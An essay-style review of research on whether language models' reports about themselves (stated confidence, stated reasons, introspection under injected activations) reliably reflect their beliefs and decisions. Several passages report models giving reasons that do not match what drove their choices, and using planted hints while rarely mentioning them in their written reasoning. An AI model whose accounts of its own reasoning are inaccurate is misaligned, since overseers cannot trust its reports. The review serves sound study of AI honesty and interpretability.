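Researchers can still check how reliable a model's reports about itself are by comparing thousands of them with what the model does, which nobody could do with one patient. They have to check each kind of report separately, since a model that reports its confidence reliably might not report its reasons reliably.

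### Stated confidence

The record for confidence is fairly good, at least in the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder also checked how much of their hidden number's predictive success they could get from a single answer, in which the model stated a probability. If C is the share of pairs that a prediction puts in the right order, and guessing gets half of them right, then

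share of performance = (C from the stated probability − 0.5) / (C from all the other answers − 0.5).

Suppose all the other answers together rank 90 per cent of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87 per cent. Guessing would rank 50 per cent correctly, so the stated probability achieves 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent, of the other answers' improvement over chance. In the best models, the measured share was over 90 per cent. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their other answers.

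Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether models have more information than their stated answers reveal. They had models state the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill, also knowing its decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease and decides to treat 100 of them. If 45 of the treated patients and only 15 of the others turn out to have the disease, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

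A model could pass this test by giving random numbers and making random decisions, so Yamin and colleagues also checked that decisions shifted steadily as the stated probability rose. Neither test requires assuming how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis. In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out, though the strongest models left out relatively little. Even a large gap would be a reason to doubt the stated probability, not to conclude that nothing belief-like guided the decision.

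The confidence a model reports helps predict when it will decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models rated their confidence before they had the option of declining. The ratings were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than a measure based on the probabilities each model gave to its possible answers, but adding the ratings to that measure improved predictions of when each model would decline.

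According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's reported confidence is more closely related to how committed it is to an answer than to whether the answer is right. This makes the reports less useful for deciding which answers to trust, but it gives some support to attributing beliefs to the model, because a person who firmly believes something false will also say they are sure of it. The bets studied by Pal and colleagues remain a problem for that attribution. Models often bet against their own estimates, so a confidence report that predicts one kind of decision may have little bearing on another.

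### Stated reasons

Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality of a drug, policy or piece of software by fitting a formula to its choices on 400 problems, which they then tested on another 100. For two drugs, A and B, the formula was

ln[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄,

where P is the probability of choosing A. Each d says how many levels better A is on one quality, from −2 to 2, and each b is the weight that the model seems to give that quality. Suppose b₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment) and 0.3 for durability. A is one level better on efficacy and two on adherence, two levels worse on durability, and equal on safety. The contributions are then 1.2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0, which add up to 1.4, so P is about 0.8. Efficacy contributes most. If the model chooses A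 and says that adherence mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match.

The 61 per cent match rate for stated reasons is not very impressive. Usually only one or two of the four qualities favoured the chosen option, so a model that named one of those favourable qualities at random would have matched roughly half the time, assuming high, medium and low ratings were equally common.

Some mismatches are harmless, because two qualities can matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the stated reason differed from the formula's in 42 per cent of them. Where the contributions were furthest apart, it differed in only 11 per cent. Some of this agreement was probably easy to reach, since the gap tends to be large when only one quality favours the choice.

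Freedman and Toni also intervened in 314 cases where the two reasons differed. Removing the quality that the formula identified changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of them, compared with 36.0 per cent for the quality that the model had named. So the named quality often mattered, but less than the one the model had not named. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports similar results from other experiments, in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

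A model's mistaken explanation of its own answer is weak evidence that it lacks beliefs. A man may choose an armchair because it resembles his grandfather's and say that he chose it for the price, but he still believes that it is comfortable. These results do undermine the practice of inferring a model's beliefs from its explanations.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: people know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. A model could describe itself accurately without privileged access, just by knowing what language models are usually like. To tell whether a model has privileged access, researchers can check whether it predicts itself better than another model can.

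Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, carried out an early test of this kind. They asked models questions such as whether their answer to a certain prompt would be an odd or an even number. Before training, the models did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. But the trained models still struggled with questions about longer outputs, such as stories.

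Llama might have outperformed GPT-4o only because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included near-twins among their 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access to its own knowledge of language, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than its near-twin's. They did not, although the models answered most of the questions correctly. A model's answers about sentences and the probabilities it assigns them seem to depend on partly different knowledge.

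Song, Mahowald and Hu gave their models no training in self-prediction, which may explain why they found less evidence of privileged access than Binder and colleagues. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that newer frontier models have privileged access to how they would respond, even without special training, but that success on one task doesn't simply carry over to others.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan count any accurate report that was partly caused by what it describes. Their example involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Gemini correctly inferred from its consistent, focused recent replies that its temperature was low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by this definition a man who reads his own temperature off a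 thermometer is introspecting. They require introspection to use a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They then tried the temperature test on four newer models. Whatever their actual temperature, the models nearly always said it was high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one. Other models could judge a model's temperature at least as well as the model itself could. The models' reports about themselves came from general knowledge about how models write.

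### Injected thoughts

Changing a model's internal states tests more directly whether its reports depend on them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a Claude model to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations just before it answered. He subtracted the average activations for other words and added the difference to the model's activations in another conversation. In that conversation, the model had been told that a researcher might inject a thought, and it was asked whether it noticed one.

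Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the word for it, and named the thought correctly. A model that had already written "dust" could have worked out from its own text that something was pushing it towards that word. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented other details, such as how the thought felt.

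The models may also have been guessing what the thought was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer they changed, Qwen detected something in up to 54 per cent of the trials with a usable answer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8 per cent were "apple". A model that could partly identify the injected concept should have made related mistakes, such as "sand" for "dust". Lederman and Mahowald think the models detected that something was unusual and then made up what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

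Injections can also make a model say yes to other questions. With one of the better settings, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of those reports.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with something. Two open models that had seemed to detect injections often reported an injection in these trials too. When the possible answers were a change to the text, a change to the activations and no change, the models failed to tell the two kinds of change apart. They may only have detected that something was odd.

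In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked models which position it was. A general sense that something was odd wouldn't be enough to answer correctly. Three models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They couldn't locate random changes of the same size, so they were not just responding to a large disturbance. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures overstate accuracy for concepts in general. The researchers also found a few attention heads that influenced which position the models named. When they made these heads attend to a different position, the models tended to name that one instead.

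Together, these experiments are good evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal states. They are much weaker evidence about belief, since a model that detects an injected thought of dust isn't reporting a belief about dust. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment that comes closer, in which models had to judge how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, against a text that said the capital was Rome. The models did better than chance. But a simple classifier that saw only the names "Paris" and "Rome" did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without using the strength of any belief.

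Singh and colleagues also doubt that current experiments show second-order computation, in which a model represents its own representations instead of just using them. Their doubt matters more for whether models introspect in a strong sense than for whether their reports are evidence of belief, because a person can sincerely say what the capital of France is without thinking about their own mind.

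### When choices and reports come from the same place

We trust the patient partly because recognising a key and saying what it is depend on shared mechanisms. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for something similar in a model. They trained a Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had a random weight for each of five qualities, such as noise and price. The model saw only which product was the right choice, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights. Because these were random, the model could not have got them from human text or common sense.

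| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's choices and the true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the model's stated weights and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Earlier in training, the model chose Samsa's washing machines well but mostly couldn't say what he cared about. This resembles D.F., who shaped her hand to fit blocks that she couldn't describe, although stating the five weights behind his preferences is harder than saying whether a block is wide. Later, the model could do both, even though nobody had trained it to state the weights.

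The researchers then trained 32 matched pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored how similar the two patterns were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

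This is some of the best evidence that a model's report can come from what guides its choices. It is also modest evidence about beliefs, because "Samsa cares most about noise" is a claim about Samsa as well as about the model's choices. But the experiment covers a narrow task. Some smaller models also learned to choose well while their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so good performance doesn't guarantee accurate reports.

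### "It says it believes it, so it does"

The simplest argument from self-report goes as follows:

1. When asked, the model says that it believes P.
2. It says this sincerely.
3. Speakers who sincerely say that they believe something usually do believe it.
4. So the model probably believes P.

The first premise is easy to check, but a single reply is weak evidence. When Sokol and colleagues argued with language models, the models first produced replies denying that the Earth is flat, and a few turns later produced replies affirming it.

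The premise about sincerity is circular. To speak sincerely is to say what one believes, so we can't know that a model is sincere without knowing that it has beliefs, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Even if nobody trained the model to lie, that doesn't show that it is sincere, because a parrot repeating a sentence isn't lying or saying what it believes.

What we know about speakers in general comes from people. It applies to language models only if their reports have similar causes to people's reports or a similar record of accuracy. Gemini's account of how it wrote the poem has neither, but the probabilities stated by the strongest models have a good record of accuracy.

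A better argument would replace the claims about sincerity and speakers with the claim that the same state causes the model to say P, draw conclusions from P and act on P. Researchers can test this, as Atkinson and colleagues did for preferences. If it is true, it supports attributing the belief to the model on most accounts of belief, but the model's statement is then only part of the evidence.

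### "Such reports show nothing"

The opposite argument starts from how models learn:

1. Models learned to talk about themselves from human text and from further training.
2. So a model would say the same things about itself whether or not it had beliefs.
3. Words that a model would produce in either case are no evidence of belief.
4. So a model's reports about itself show nothing about its beliefs.

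The third premise follows from Bayes' theorem. The step from the first premise to the second works for very general statements. Developers can train a model to say "I have beliefs" or "As an AI, I have no beliefs", and either sentence is better evidence about the training than about the model.

A language model's specific reports about itself can be evidence of what it believes, even though it learned to talk about beliefs from human text. That text doesn't determine whether the model should give one patient a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease and another 70 per cent, or how much Samsa minds noise. When such reports vary from case to case and predict what the model does, the best explanation is that the reports and the behaviour share a cause. Children also learn to talk about beliefs from other people, and that doesn't make what they say meaningless.

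A sceptic can fairly reply that the hospital's risk calculator also displays a number that predicts its recommendations. Specific reports are good evidence of which belief a model has, if it has any, but weaker evidence that it has beliefs at all. To judge that, we have to look at how widely the model uses the state behind the report.

The same reasoning applies when a model reports nothing. Its denial carries as much weight as a patient's only on subjects where its reports have proved reliable. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, a probe could still detect it where the answer formed, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Yet without that training, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched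 controls when questioned.
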